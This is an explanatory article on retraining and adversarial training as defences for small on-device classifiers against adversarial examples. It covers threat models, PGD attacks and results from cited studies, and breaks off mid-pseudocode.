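# Adversarial training and retraining as defences for small on-device classifiers

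## What an on-device classifier is, and what the two defences do to it

An on-device classifier is a machine-learning model that sorts inputs into categories on the phone, sensor or microcontroller that collected them, without sending the data to a server. A doorbell may use one to detect people, and a speaker may use one to recognise its name. Like larger models, these classifiers can be fooled by inputs that someone has deliberately altered, often too slightly for a person to notice. Two defences are meant to prevent this by changing how the maker trains the model. In retraining, the maker attacks a finished model, adds the altered inputs to the training data with their correct labels, and trains again. In adversarial training, the maker attacks the model during training, generating new altered inputs for each batch of data based on the model's current state.

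Most such classifiers are neural networks, which are layers of simple arithmetic whose result depends on thousands or millions of adjustable numbers called weights or parameters. During training, a program measures how wrong the output is (the loss), works out which direction each weight should move to lower the loss (the gradient), and moves all the weights a little. Both defences keep this procedure but change the data it uses. The finished network is as large as before and runs as fast, which is most of the defences' appeal on a device with limited memory and computing power.

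### Three small classifiers

The usual reference models for microcontrollers come from MLPerf Tiny, a benchmark suite that more than 50 organisations built to compare low-power hardware. *MLPerf Tiny Benchmark* (Banbury, Janapa Reddi et al., 2021) describes two image classifiers. The first, a 96 KB cut-down version of ResNet (a common design for image networks), sorts 32 by 32 pixel colour pictures from the CIFAR-10 dataset into ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks. The second, a slimmed MobileNetV1 of 325 KB, detects whether there is a person in a 96 by 96 pixel picture.

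Sound models can be even smaller. The suite's keyword spotter, which recognises ten command words, has 38,600 parameters and takes up 52.5 KB. MLCommons, the consortium that runs the benchmark, has since added a wake-word detector that detects the name "Marvin" in a continuous recording. The test recording lasts 20 minutes and contains the word 50 times among music, speech and traffic. A detection counts only if it comes within a second of the word's end. According to MLCommons, the typical network in the suite has fewer than one million parameters and runs on chips that operate at 10 to 250 MHz and draw less than 50 milliwatts.

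The devices that run these models have little memory. *TinyML Security* (Huckelberry, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of threats to machine learning on microcontrollers, compares a typical board with 640 KB of memory to a Samsung phone with 8 GB, more than ten thousand times as much. It also cites a keyword-spotting network that needs 216 KB of working memory on a board with 320 KB. The sensor code, the radio and any security software must share the rest.

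Phones can hold bigger classifiers. SafetyCore, a system service Google introduced on Android in November 2024, includes one that detects sensitive content such as nudity. The Google Messages app uses it to blur pictures and show a warning. The model takes a 224 by 224 pixel colour image and returns four scores. *Breaking SafetyCore* (Guyomard, Mauvisseau and Paindavoine, 2025) showed that an attacker with the phone in hand could extract the model and alter images so that it misclassified them.

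Models like these commonly store their weights as 8-bit integers, converted from the 32-bit numbers used in training. This conversion, called quantisation, uses two constants, a scale *s* and a zero point *z*. A weight *w* becomes the whole number nearest to *w*/*s* + *z*, limited to the 8-bit range, and the device reads an integer *q* back as *s*(*q* − *z*). With a scale of 0.01 and a zero point of 0, a weight of 0.537 becomes 54 and reads back as 0.54. The TinyML survey reports up to four times less storage and at least three times the speed. The loss in accuracy can be small. Banbury and colleagues measured 92.2% for the keyword spotter before quantisation and 91.6% after. Quantisation does not protect the model, though, since the rounded weights stay close to the originals.

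### Attacks, budgets and scores

An adversarial example is an input altered on purpose, usually slightly, so that a classifier gets it wrong. An attacker can make one by using the gradient of the loss with respect to the input to increase the loss, much as training uses the gradient with respect to the weights to reduce it. Projected gradient descent (PGD) does this in several small steps, after each one pulling the input back within a fixed distance of the original input.

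That limit is the perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon), and it must be stated with a norm, which is a way of measuring the size of a change. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. The L2 norm is the straight-line distance, or the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and the L0 norm is the number of values changed.

A CIFAR-10 picture consists of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 colour values, each between 0 and 255. Under an L∞ budget of 8/255, a red value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128, and every other value can change by as much at the same time. If all of them move the full eight levels, the change has an L2 size of (8/255) × √3072, or about 1.74, with brightness rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The same L∞ budget on an image of SafetyCore's input size, which has 49 times as many values, allows an L2 change of about 12.2. Small changes do damage because their effects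 on the loss add up. If *g* is the gradient of the loss at the picture, changing every value by ε in its worst direction raises the loss by roughly ε times the sum of the absolute entries of *g*, a sum with thousands of terms.

A threat model states what the attacker may change, by how much, and what the attacker knows about the classifier. Huckelberry, Garavagno and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking TinyML*, give a worked one for the two MLPerf Tiny image models. Their attacker:

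- wants the model to misclassify slightly changed images, within an L∞ budget of 8/255;
- has the device for a while and can feed images straight to the chip, past the camera;
- sees only the final label, with no confidence scores;
- does not know the weights or the design, but knows that the model is an 8-bit one and owns a stock of similar pictures.

This is a black-box attacker. A white-box attacker also has the weights and can compute gradients directly. An attacker without the weights can still develop an attack on a substitute model and use it against the target. This is called a transferred attack, and in this study such attacks did considerable harm to the 8-bit models. Huckelberry and colleagues call a perturbation budget of 8/255 the standard, but the dangers they open with are a sticker on a licence plate and a pattern printed on clothing. A sticker changes a few pixels by far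 more than 8/255, so robustness within that budget is no evidence of robustness to stickers.

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that the model classifies correctly, and robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. If a model labels 8,500 of 10,000 test pictures correctly, and 3,000 after PGD at 8/255, its clean accuracy is 85% and its robust accuracy is 30%. The robust figure is only an upper limit, because a better attack within the same budget could lower it.

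The choice of attack therefore matters a great deal when testing a defence. A stored-example test scores the defended model on attacked inputs computed against an earlier version or a different model. An adaptive attack targets the defended model itself, with knowledge of the defence. If a maker attacks version 1, trains version 2 on the results and then tests version 2 on attacks computed against version 1, that is a stored-example test, even if the test pictures are new. A real attacker who gets hold of version 2 will attack it directly. AutoAttack, a fixed ensemble of four attacks, is a common way to test the defended model directly, but it isn't tailored to any particular defence.

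Alatawi (2026), in *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS*, shows how much a defence can improve results on a stored-example test. Alatawi computed eight kinds of attack on one neural network and tried them on other detectors of malicious network traffic. With a defended ensemble of models, the average share of attacks classified as normal traffic fell from 0.41 to 0.03. Alatawi rightly limits the claim to transferred attacks, since the figure does not cover an attacker who computes attacks on the defended ensemble itself.

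Even an attack on the right model can fail when adversarial inputs exist. In gradient masking, the model appears robust because the attack gets no useful gradient. Rounding to 8 bits can cause this because it makes the output change in steps, and the gradient is exactly zero on the flat part of each step.

### What changes once the model is on the device

Anyone who holds a device, which can include an attacker, has direct access to the model on it, whereas users can reach a model on a server only through an interface its owner controls.

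Extraction comes first, because it turns a black-box attacker into a white-box one. *SoK* (Nayan, Guo and colleagues, 2024) reviews the research on it. An early study searched 16,500 apps from Google Play and recovered 211 deep-learning models; developers had obfuscated 39.2% of them and encrypted 19.2%. A later study of three app stores found that 34% to 76% of the models had no protection, depending on the store. It also found one model shared by more than 80 apps, so an attack developed on one copy could work against all of them. These counts are some years old and cover Android apps. Common microcontrollers can protect their memory from being read, but according to the TinyML survey, the lightest chips protect only part of it.

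An attacker who cannot extract the model can still query it repeatedly. A web service can cap requests or watch for suspicious patterns. The survey notes that a microcontroller may lack the computing power for such monitoring, and that capping classifications can stop a device from doing its job if it has to watch continuously. However, the attack takes effort, because someone has to hold the device and get inputs into it. Largely for that reason, the survey gives adversarial examples a medium severity of 4.2 out of 10 on a standard industry scale, compared with 7.5 for tampering with model updates.

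The maker may be unable to change the model after the device ships. Many microcontrollers store the program and model as one block, so replacing the model means rewriting the whole block. Huckelberry, Garavagno and colleagues call updates "difficult or impossible" for many embedded systems. Newer tools can replace only the model, or a single layer of it.

Small devices also have little capacity for defences that work while the model runs. Feature squeezing, for example, reduces the number of colours in an image and smooths it to detect attacks. The extra computation is minor on a laptop but not trivial on a chip without hardware for such arithmetic. PixelDefend cleans each input with a second neural network, and the survey rules it out for microcontrollers. Retraining and adversarial training need extra computation only on the maker's computers, before release.

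### Telling the two defences apart

One question separates them: which version of the model did the attack target?

Ordinary training produces weights θ₀. In retraining, the maker computes attacked inputs against θ₀, adds them to the training data with correct labels and trains again, which gives new weights θ₁. Retraining stops there, without running the attack against θ₁. In iterated retraining, the maker also attacks θ₁, adds the inputs that fool it, trains again to get θ₂, and repeats this until the attack yields no new examples.

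Adversarial training generates attacks while the model is being trained, without starting from a finished model or keeping a store of attacked inputs. At step *t* the program takes a batch of data, computes attacks against the current weights θₜ, and uses the attacked batch to update the weights to θₜ₊₁. It then discards those inputs and attacks the next batch against θₜ₊₁, so the examples are never more than one update out of date.

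Guyomard and colleagues give the main argument against relying on stored examples. An image has so many pixel values that countless variants lie close to any adversarial example, and the others can still fool a model that has learned to resist one of them. This is plausible reasoning about high-dimensional inputs, but it doesn't establish how much a large and varied set of stored examples would help.

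The literature does not consistently distinguish adversarial training from retraining. Alatawi defines adversarial training as adding adversarial examples to the training process, and Guyomard and colleagues define it in nearly the same way. Both definitions fit either procedure. Alatawi computed the attacks on a separate network, not an earlier version of the detectors, and then retrained the detectors on a mixture of clean and attacked samples. By the question above, that is retraining. Nayan and colleagues list "adversarial training" among the protections against model theft, which is a different purpose.

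So a reader has to identify the defence from the procedure. The methods section should specify which network supplied the gradients and whether the program recomputed the attacks after the weights changed. If it specifies neither, the reader can't tell from the label which defence the paper used.

### How little evidence comes from small devices

Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting On-Device AI Inference*, reviewed 71 works from 2019 to 2025: ten earlier surveys, 17 papers presenting attacks and 44 presenting defences. Adversarial attacks are the largest group of attacks, with six of the 17 papers. They found no defence paper aimed at adversarial attacks. Most of the defences, 27 of the 44, protect the model as intellectual property.

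The TinyML survey, two years older, gives a much more favourable assessment. It calls training-based defences the "most realistic" answer to adversarial examples on microcontrollers, yet a systematic search found none.

Part of the answer is the review's scope. It admitted papers that deal with the inference phase, when the model runs on the user's device, and adversarial training happens before that. Its five categories of defence are splitting the model up, controlling access, obfuscation, and two kinds of secure hardware, so a paper about training would not have fit any of them. The review also sorts papers by main purpose, which hides some overlap. For example, it describes the FakeNN system as a defence against both theft and adversarial attacks, but lists it only under theft.

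The defence query had no term for adversarial training or robustness, but the search could still have found papers on the subject, because that query included the plain word "defence", the attack query included "adversarial", and the reviewers pooled the results of both. The search was more restrictive in requiring a phrase such as "on-device inference", "mobile AI" or "TinyML" in the title, abstract or keywords. A paper that mentioned only microcontrollers or quantised networks would have been excluded. Preprints would have been excluded too.

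The survey judged defences by whether a microcontroller has the resources to run them, which is a narrower test than its verdict suggests. A defence that adds nothing at run time passes easily. On whether the defence protects the model, the survey relies largely on one set of microcontroller experiments, by Costa and Pinto. It counted about 347 publications on TinyML models, hardware and software between 2015 and 2023, and nine on security, which is hardly more encouraging than the later review's count. The two verdicts are compatible, because adversarial training fits on a small device but few people have measured what it achieves there. Most of the figures for either defence therefore come from networks too large for any microcontroller.

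## Retraining on perturbed samples

Retraining adds samples from successful attacks to fill gaps in the training data. This also changes the model's weights, so the new model may have different weak points.

### The steps and their choices

The maker starts by choosing an attack. A strong one is usually better, because retraining on it may also protect against weaker ones. *Reinforcement Learning Platform for Adversarial Black-box Attacks with Custom Distortion Filters* (2025) compared three attacks that query an image classifier without access to its weights. A model retrained on examples from RLAB, the platform's own attack, had an error rate of 7.81% under SimBA, an older attack, while a model retrained on SimBA's examples had an error rate of 88.6% under RLAB. However, the third attack, Square, still fooled the RLAB-retrained model about half the time.

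The attacks used for retraining have to resemble ones an attacker can carry out. Tong, Li and colleagues (2017) tested this on detectors of malicious PDF files in *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features*. Changing a detector's input numbers directly is convenient, but some of the resulting combinations match no working file. Detectors that look at file structure remained vulnerable to an attack called EvadeML after being retrained this way. EvadeML rewrites real files and checks that they still do harm. The equivalent mistake for a doorbell camera would be to retrain on altered pixel values when an attacker can only change what is in front of the lens.

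Next, the maker runs the attack on the trained model, using the training inputs and setting the test inputs aside. An altered input that the maker generated keeps the label of its original, provided the change is small enough for that label to remain true. Attacked inputs collected from devices in use have no label. *Evaluating a Simple Retraining Strategy as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks* (Thakur, Ding and Li, 2020) suggests giving each of these the label of the nearest original image by L2 distance. This gave the right label for about 98% of attacked images in two data sets. The figure probably depends on having each image's original in the collection, since nearest-neighbour matching of pixels does poorly on new photographs. The maker won't have the original of a picture attacked on a customer's device.

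Another option is to give attacked inputs their own class. Alatawi retrained the network-traffic detectors with three labels (normal, attack and adversarial), and the attacks' average success rate fell from 0.56 to 0.25, though unevenly across attack types. The extra label lets a device raise an alarm as well as reject the input. But it also makes the model more likely to rely on features of the stored attacks, which a new attack may not have.

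Retraining also requires choosing a ratio of original to attacked inputs, and no ratio suits every case. Too few attacked inputs may change little, and too many may outweigh the original data. *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) hardened a film-review sentiment classifier and got its best results from further training on attacked sentences alone, which surprised the researchers. The usual starting point is to keep all the original data and try several amounts of attacked data, scoring each retrained model on clean inputs and under a fresh attack.

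When retraining, the maker can continue from the existing weights or start over. Continuing is quicker, but starting over avoids training on the old data before the new data, and it works for algorithms that can't update a finished model.

Finally, the maker attacks the new model, either just to test it or, in iterated retraining, to begin the next round.

### A two-feature example

Suppose a classifier multiplies each of two features by its own weight, adds the results, and answers "positive" if the total is above zero. It has no bias term (a constant added to the score). The training data are a positive point, (1, 1), and a negative point, (−1, −1). Without a bias term, the classifier treats the two points symmetrically, so it is enough to follow the positive one. The attacker may move each feature by up to 0.4.

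Training produces the weights (2, −1). They give (1, 1) a score of 2 − 1 = 1, so the classifier labels it correctly. The attacker lowers the first feature and raises the second. The new point, (0.6, 1.4), has a score of 1.2 − 1.4 = −0.2, so the classifier mislabels it.

The maker adds (0.6, 1.4) to the data as a positive point and retrains the model. Suppose the new weights are (−1, 2). They score 1 on the original point and 2.2 on the added one, so the model passes a test on the stored examples. But a new attack can move the features in the opposite direction, to (1.4, 0.6), where the score is −1.4 + 1.2 = −0.2, so after one round of retraining the model is exactly as vulnerable as before.

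In the second round the maker adds (1.4, 0.6) as well. Training on all three points can lead to the weights (1, 1), which give each point a score of 2. The attacker's strongest perturbed sample is now (0.6, 0.6), which still has a positive score of 1.2, so the attack no longer fools the model.

In this example, any weights that classify all three points correctly are safe. If the two weights have opposite signs, the worst attack is one of the two added points, and the model already classifies both correctly. If neither weight is negative, the worst attack is (0.6, 0.6), which keeps 60% of the original score.

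This example was easy for two reasons. First, an attack on a linear classifier does the most damage at a corner of the region the attacker can reach, and two features give only four corners. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values and therefore 2^3072 corners, so iterated retraining can work there only if a tiny fraction of them is enough to determine the model. Second, the example relies on a training method that accepts any weights that fit the data. A method that maximises the margin between the classes, such as a support vector machine, would have chosen the direction (1, 1) at the start.

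### The RAD algorithm and its guarantee

Li, Vorobeychik and Chen (2016), in *A General Retraining Framework for Scalable Adversarial Classification*, turned this cycle into an algorithm called RAD (retraining with adversarial examples) and proved a guarantee for it. Their classifier sorts inputs into benign and malicious, as a spam filter does, and only the senders of malicious inputs alter them. RAD runs as follows:

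1. Train on the original data plus the store of attacked inputs, which is empty at first.
2. Attack the new weights, starting from every malicious input in the training data.
3. Add each result that the store does not yet contain, labelled malicious.
4. Return to step 1, unless step 3 added nothing.

The guarantee concerns adversarial risk, which is the total loss on the training data after the attacker has altered every malicious input. When RAD stops, the attack on the final weights produces only inputs that are already in the store, so the final training loss includes the loss on each of them. It also includes the losses on the other stored inputs. Because those losses are never negative, the final training loss is at least as large as the adversarial risk.

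In symbols, let ℓ(θ, *x*) ≥ 0 be the loss of weights θ on input *x* with its correct label, and let *A*(θ, *x*) be the input that the attack makes from *x* against θ. Let *B* be the benign training inputs, *M* the malicious ones, and *S*(*x*) the stored inputs made from *x*. A penalty *p*(θ) ≥ 0 discourages large weights. The adversarial risk is

*R*(θ) = Σ_{x∈B} ℓ(θ, *x*) + Σ_{x∈M} ℓ(θ, *A*(θ, *x*)) + *p*(θ),

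and the training loss in the last round is

*L*(θ) = Σ_{x∈B} ℓ(θ, *x*) + Σ_{x∈M} [ ℓ(θ, *x*) + Σ_{z∈S(x)} ℓ(θ, *z*) ] + *p*(θ).

Let θ* be the final weights. Because the last attack added nothing, *A*(θ*, *x*) belongs to *S*(*x*) for every malicious *x*. The square bracket therefore contains the term ℓ(θ*, *A*(θ*, *x*)), and its other terms are at least zero. Adding up over all inputs gives

*L*(θ*) ≥ *R*(θ*) ≥ min_θ *R*(θ).

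Li and colleagues state the result for the right-hand side, the lowest adversarial risk any weights could achieve. The middle term is more useful to a maker because it is the risk of the model that will ship. Adversarial training uses a min-max objective to target much the same quantity without storing perturbed samples.

The guarantee covers only the training inputs and the attack that the maker ran. If a real attacker finds better alterations than the maker's program did, the store does not contain them and the bound no longer applies.

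Li and colleagues point out that the guarantee is also lost if the maker removes or re-weights added inputs, for example to restore the original balance of classes. In the two-feature example, suppose the maker had replaced (0.6, 1.4) with (1.4, 0.6) in the second round instead of keeping both. The original weights (2, −1) classify the two remaining points correctly, so training could return to those weights and the cycle could repeat forever.

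The guarantee also requires RAD to run until the attack finds nothing new, which always happens eventually if the attack can produce only a finite number of different inputs. Stopping after a fixed number of rounds gives no guarantee.

Few attacks are certain to find the best alteration, so Li and colleagues extended the result to an attack that sometimes misses it. Their attack changes one randomly chosen feature at a time, and restarting it from several random points makes a miss less likely. The extended bound is the number of errors plus an allowance for misses. With 1,000 malicious inputs and a 1% chance of missing the best alteration of each, the allowance is about 19 errors at 95% confidence.

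Even when all the conditions hold, the bound is useful only if the final training loss is low. A very small classifier may be unable to fit both the original data and the whole store. RAD could still stop, but with a loss so high that the bound rules out very little.

### Results on spam and digits

Li and colleagues tested RAD on emails from the Enron collection and on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. They first cut the emails down to 30 yes-or-no features because the method they compared RAD with, which minimises adversarial risk directly, can't handle many more. RAD scored nearly as well as this method and ran much faster.

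The experiments used 2,000 word frequencies as features for the emails and all 784 pixels for the digits. The models tested were logistic regression, a linear support vector machine and a neural network with three hidden layers. The two linear models need about one weight per feature, so even a basic microcontroller could hold them.

The attack in these tests balanced getting past the classifier against a penalty for changing the input, with no fixed perturbation budget, and the researchers varied the penalty. When it was low, the ordinary classifiers did much worse, especially the linear ones on spam. The retrained classifiers did about equally well at every penalty level. On unaltered inputs, they were never significantly worse than the ordinary ones. In a smaller test on spam, retraining still worked when the attacker used a different penalty formula from the one used in retraining. RAD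 stopped after 5 to 20 rounds.

The evidence is weaker for the neural network than for the linear models, because the retrained network may only have resisted a weak attack. With a linear score and continuous features, the attack finds the best alteration, as the proof requires. On a neural network, it can get stuck at a poor one. Some of the digits that fooled the undefended networks no longer looked like the original digit, whereas gradient attacks such as PGD usually need much smaller changes.

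### Two early tests of a single round

In *Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks for Malware Classification*, Grosse, Papernot and colleagues (2016) tried one round of retraining on an Android malware detector. Their network had two hidden layers of only 200 neurons each, but it took 545,333 yes-or-no features as input, so the first layer alone had about 109 million weights. The white-box attacker could add up to 20 features to an app by editing its manifest, the file that lists the app's components and permissions.

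The researchers added 20, 100 or 250 attacked samples to the training data, trained for one more pass, and ran a new attack on the retrained network. The best result came from adding 100 samples to a network trained on batches with 30% malware, which cut the share of previously detected malware that got past it from 73% to 67%. With 250 samples, the share rose to as much as 79%. The share hardly changed for a network trained on batches with 50% malware, going from 69% to 68% with 250 samples.

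Even the six-point gain may be due to chance. Elsewhere in the paper, an undefended network with the same design and malware share has a rate of 63%, so two training runs can differ by more than the gain from retraining. Grosse and colleagues suggested repeating the cycle, which RAD does.

Thakur and colleagues tested one round of retraining on larger image models. For CIFAR-10 they used VGG16, which has about 15 million weights in its usual form for that data set. At 8 bits per weight, it is about 150 times the size of the 96 KB MLPerf Tiny model. For TinyImageNet, a set of 64 by 64 pixel images in 200 classes, they used a ResNet. The table gives their results after adding as many attacked images as originals.

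| Attack | Data set | Fooled before retraining | Correct on stored-type attacked images after retraining | Fooled after retraining | Attack recomputed on the retrained model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAP | CIFAR-10 | 82% | 91% | 13% | Not stated |
| GAP | TinyImageNet | 92% | 66% | 22% | Not stated |
| FGSM | CIFAR-10 | 93% | 90% | 45% | Yes |
| FGSM | TinyImageNet | 98% | 69% | 48% | Yes |
| DeepFool | CIFAR-10 | 99% | 90% | 99% | Yes |
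| DeepFool | TinyImageNet | 99% | 71% | 99% | Yes |
| Carlini-Wagner | CIFAR-10 | 100% | 91% | 99% | Yes |
| Carlini-Wagner | TinyImageNet | 99% | 70–71% | 99% | Yes |

The fooling rate fell sharply for GAP, which trains a neural network to produce one fixed pattern and adds it to every image. The pattern changes each colour value by at most 10 levels. After the CIFAR-10 model was retrained with only 9,000 attacked images added to the 50,000 originals, GAP fooled it just 26% of the time.

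Thakur and colleagues write that they re-attacked the retrained model, but don't say whether they trained a new generator against it. If they reused the old one, the low figures come from a test on stored examples. The two kinds of test can give very different results. In *Mal-D2GAN* (2025), five retrained malware detectors caught every stored example from a generator, but at most 15% of the generator's output after it had trained against them.

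The 99% figures are also hard to interpret. DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner search for the smallest change that fools the model, with no fixed limit on its size, so they succeed against almost any model. The useful measure is how large the change had to be, which Thakur and colleagues don't report. The RLAB researchers measured it and found that their attack needed more steps and a larger L2 change after retraining.

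The FGSM result is clearer because the attack has a perturbation budget, here 0.07, or about 18/255 if brightness runs from 0 to 1. FGSM takes a single step in the direction that raises the loss. Retraining roughly halved its success rate, but a PGD attack with several steps might have succeeded more often.

Thakur and colleagues conclude that retraining is an easy defence, because a real attacker is unlikely to have continuous access to a model's gradients. That assumption is weak on a phone or sensor, since an attacker who extracts the model can compute the gradients.

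### Stored and fresh examples compared

Two studies from 2026 directly compared stored examples with examples recomputed during training. In *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*, Rivas and Frank (2026) used a logistic regression and a network with 64 hidden units (about 6,700 weights), both small enough for any microcontroller. The models predicted from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. A white-box PGD attack could change six numeric fields, such as age and weekly working hours, by up to 0.3 standard deviations each.

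For the stored version, they added ten attacked copies of the training data, all computed against an undefended model. They then attacked each finished model afresh and measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two classes. Under attack, the network scored 62.8% with no defence, 74.2% with adversarial training and 4.5% after retraining on the stored copies. Logistic regression scored 64.1%, 71.9% and 29.6% respectively. The network's clean accuracy did not reveal the drop, as it was 78.3% before retraining and 78.6% after.

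The cause is probably the same as in the two-feature example. Against a fixed linear model, the attack shifts all positive inputs one way and all negative inputs the opposite way, so the direction of the shift in the stored copies reveals the label. A model trained on them can learn to rely on that direction, and a fresh attack then shifts inputs in the direction that indicates the wrong label. Rivas and Frank did not test this explanation. They kept only averages for the stored version, so its variation between runs is unknown, but the drop is too large to attribute to ordinary variation.

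Cairns, Brito da Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Streaming Adversarial Robustness in Fuzzy ARTMAP*, studied Fuzzy ARTMAP, a very different kind of classifier. It stores thousands of prototypes, called categories, and gives each input the label of the best match. It trains on each example once. Choosing a single best match leaves no useful gradient, so they attacked a smooth approximation of the model with PGD. They used four sets of small greyscale images and L∞ budgets from 0.05 to 0.35 on a brightness scale of 0 to 1, all larger than 8/255. The table shows robust accuracy averaged over those budgets, counting only images that the model classified correctly before the attack.

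| Data set | No defence | All stored examples | All fresh examples | Stored, only those that fool the model | Fresh, only those that fool the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| USPS digits | 21.7% | 12.6% | 25.9% | 25.4% | 24.7% |
| MNIST digits | 61.5% | 14.8% | 51.2% | 53.6% | 53.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 24.4% | 14.9% | 34.0% | 35.1% | 34.8% |
| EMNIST letters | 37.1% | 13.0% | 26.9% | 27.2% | 25.8% |

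Against an adaptive attack, training on all the stored examples was worse than no defence on every data set. But it could improve robustness to attacks transferred from a separate network. On USPS, it raised average robust accuracy under these attacks from 48.4% to 63.8%, while training on fresh examples raised it only to 57.3%. A maker who tested only with transferred attacks would have picked the version that was weakest against an adaptive attack.

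The last two columns show the results of training only on attacked images that fooled the model at that moment. Here, stored and fresh examples did about equally well. On MNIST and EMNIST, all four versions in the table did worse than no defence. So recomputing the attack isn't always enough, and the choice of which examples to learn from can matter as much.

Retraining also made these models larger. On USPS, training on the stored examples increased the number of categories from about 6,000 to 12,000. A classifier that stores prototypes may therefore become too large for the device, whereas a neural network stays the same size when it is trained on more data.

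Both studies computed their stored examples once, against one early model. Neither tested iterated retraining, so their results are evidence against a single round of retraining but not against RAD.

### Where retraining works, and signs of failure

Retraining is most useful against an attack that the maker has already seen and expects to meet again in the same form. Tong and colleagues hardened four PDF detectors by repeatedly retraining them on the EvadeML attack. All four then resisted it, but the hardened detectors were fragile against other attacks on real files.

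Retraining also works with any learning algorithm, because it needs only a way to attack the model and a way to train it. Most other defences need gradients or a particular type of model. Tong and colleagues chose retraining because no other defence applied to all their detectors, which were support vector machines with mostly yes-or-no features. *Do You Think You Can Hold Me?* (2022), another malware study, uses it for the same reason.

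Retraining on perturbed samples matters for devices that use decision trees, which have no gradients. In *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015) found that boosted trees and random forests, two common types of model that combine decision trees, were the easiest to fool in a test on handwritten digits. Boosting builds its trees in rounds, and the researchers added perturbed inputs to the training data in every round, more than 11 million in total. The resulting model was much harder to fool and no less accurate. This method is closer to adversarial training than to one-round retraining because each round uses new attacks on the current model.

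Retraining has most clearly failed when the model does well on stored examples but badly under a fresh attack. Even a real improvement on stored examples may not come from the attacked data. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) tested malware files altered by 10 bytes to fool one model. The files fooled that model 90% of the time, but fooled a model trained with a different random seed and no attacked inputs only 35% of the time. A maker can check whether the attacked data helped by retraining a second copy without it and comparing the two.

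Another warning sign is that later rounds keep finding as many new examples as earlier ones. One round isn't enough to judge this, because results can vary between rounds. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers*, robustness rose over 100 rounds, which took about two hours in total, but it fluctuated considerably from one round to the next.

Retraining can also damage ordinary performance. *Uncovering and Understanding FPR Manipulation Attack in Industrial IoT Networks* (2026) retrained detectors of malicious traffic with 5, 10 or 25 attacked samples for every 100 originals of the same type. All the detectors learned to recognise the attacked samples, but one detector's accuracy fell to about 52% even with the fewest attacked samples. Its precision (the share of its alarms that are correct) dropped by 99% for port scanning and by 46% for password attacks. When most of the test data belongs to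 one easy class, overall accuracy barely reflects such losses, so the maker needs to check each class separately.

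## Adversarial training

Adversarial training replaces the stored examples of retraining with new attacks at every weight update.

### The min-max objective

Adversarial training looks for the weights that do best against the worst permitted change to each input:

min_θ (1/*n*) Σᵢ max_{‖δᵢ‖∞ ≤ ε} ℓ(θ, *x*ᵢ + δᵢ)

θ stands for the weights, *n* for the number of training inputs and *x*ᵢ for one of them. The attacker adds δᵢ to *x*ᵢ, and no entry of δᵢ may be larger than the perturbation budget ε. As before, ℓ is the loss with the correct label. The attacker chooses the change to each input that raises the loss most (the inner "max"), and the maker chooses the weights that make the average of these worst losses lowest (the outer "min"). Because the attacker chooses after the weights are set, the weights have to withstand attacks aimed specifically at them.

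For a neural network, finding the exact inner maximum is usually impractical, so training substitutes an attack that comes close. For a linear classifier the exact answer is short. Let the score be *w*·*x* + *b*, and write the label *y* as +1 or −1. The margin *y*(*w*·*x* + *b*) is positive when the classifier is right. Adding δ changes the margin by the sum of the terms *y* *w*ⱼ δⱼ, and the attacker may choose each δⱼ separately between −ε and ε. The lowest possible value of each term is −ε|*w*ⱼ|, which the attacker gets by setting δⱼ = −ε *y* sign(*w*ⱼ). Adding up the terms gives

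worst margin = *y*(*w*·*x* + *b*) − ε Σⱼ |*w*ⱼ|.

In the earlier two-feature example, the weights (2, −1) gave a margin of 1, which fell by 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 to the −0.2 found there.

Doubling all the weights and *b* doubles both terms, so a model can't become robust just by producing larger scores. It needs a large margin relative to its total absolute weight. Suppose a pixel is on average 0.01 brighter than the midpoint in one class and 0.01 darker in the other, with brightness running from 0 to 1. Each unit of weight on that pixel adds 0.01 to the average clean margin. Under a budget of 8/255, or about 0.031, it also lets the attacker subtract 0.031, so the weight lowers the average worst-case margin. Ordinary training uses thousands of such weak features because together they improve accuracy. The min-max objective favours dropping them and relying on features that differ between the classes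 by more than the attacker can change, which is one reason clean accuracy usually falls.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, derived the adversarial training objective for logistic regression. Their model's error rate in telling handwritten threes from sevens rose from 1.6% to 99% under an attack with a budget of 0.25. They also compared the objective with L1 weight decay, which adds a penalty on Σ|*w*ⱼ| to the loss. That penalty applies however large the margin is, whereas in adversarial training the ε term sits inside the loss and stops mattering once the margin is large enough. Weight decay can still give a linear model some protection. On the same digits, *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay* (2018) reports error rates under attack of 43% with L1 decay and 64% with L2 decay, at a clean error of about 4%.

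### One training step with PGD

The usual attack inside the training loop is PGD. The example below shows one training update on a batch of pictures, using ten PGD steps of 2/255 and a budget of 8/255. It tracks the red value of 120 from earlier, which can range from 112 to 128.

1. **Random start.** The program shifts every colour value by a random amount of up to 8 levels. The red value becomes, say, 123.
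2. **Gradient sign.** It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to every colour value and keeps only the signs. Suppose the sign for the red value is positive.
3. **Step.** It moves every value 2 levels in the direction of its sign, so 123 becomes 125.
4. **Projection.** It pulls back any value that has gone more than 8 levels from the original or outside the range 0 to 255.
5. **Repeat.** It does steps 2 to 4 ten times in all. If the sign stays positive, the red value goes to 127, then to 129, which the projection cuts to 128, and stays there.
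6. **Weight update.** It computes the loss on the final pictures with their correct labels and adjusts the weights to reduce it.

The attack uses only the sign of the gradient because, in the linear case, the worst change moves every value by the full budget. Ten steps of 2 levels cover 20 levels, enough for a value to cross the whole 16-level permitted range if the random start put it at the wrong end.

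In pseudocode, with brightness from 0 to 1:

```
for each batch (x, y):
    delta = random values between -8/255 and 8/255
    delta = clip(x + delta, 0, 1) - x
    repeat 10 times:
        g = gradient of loss(theta, x + delta, y) with respect to delta
        delta = delta + (2/255) * sign(g)
        delta = clip(delta, -8/255, 8/255)
        delta = clip(x + delta, 0, 1) - x
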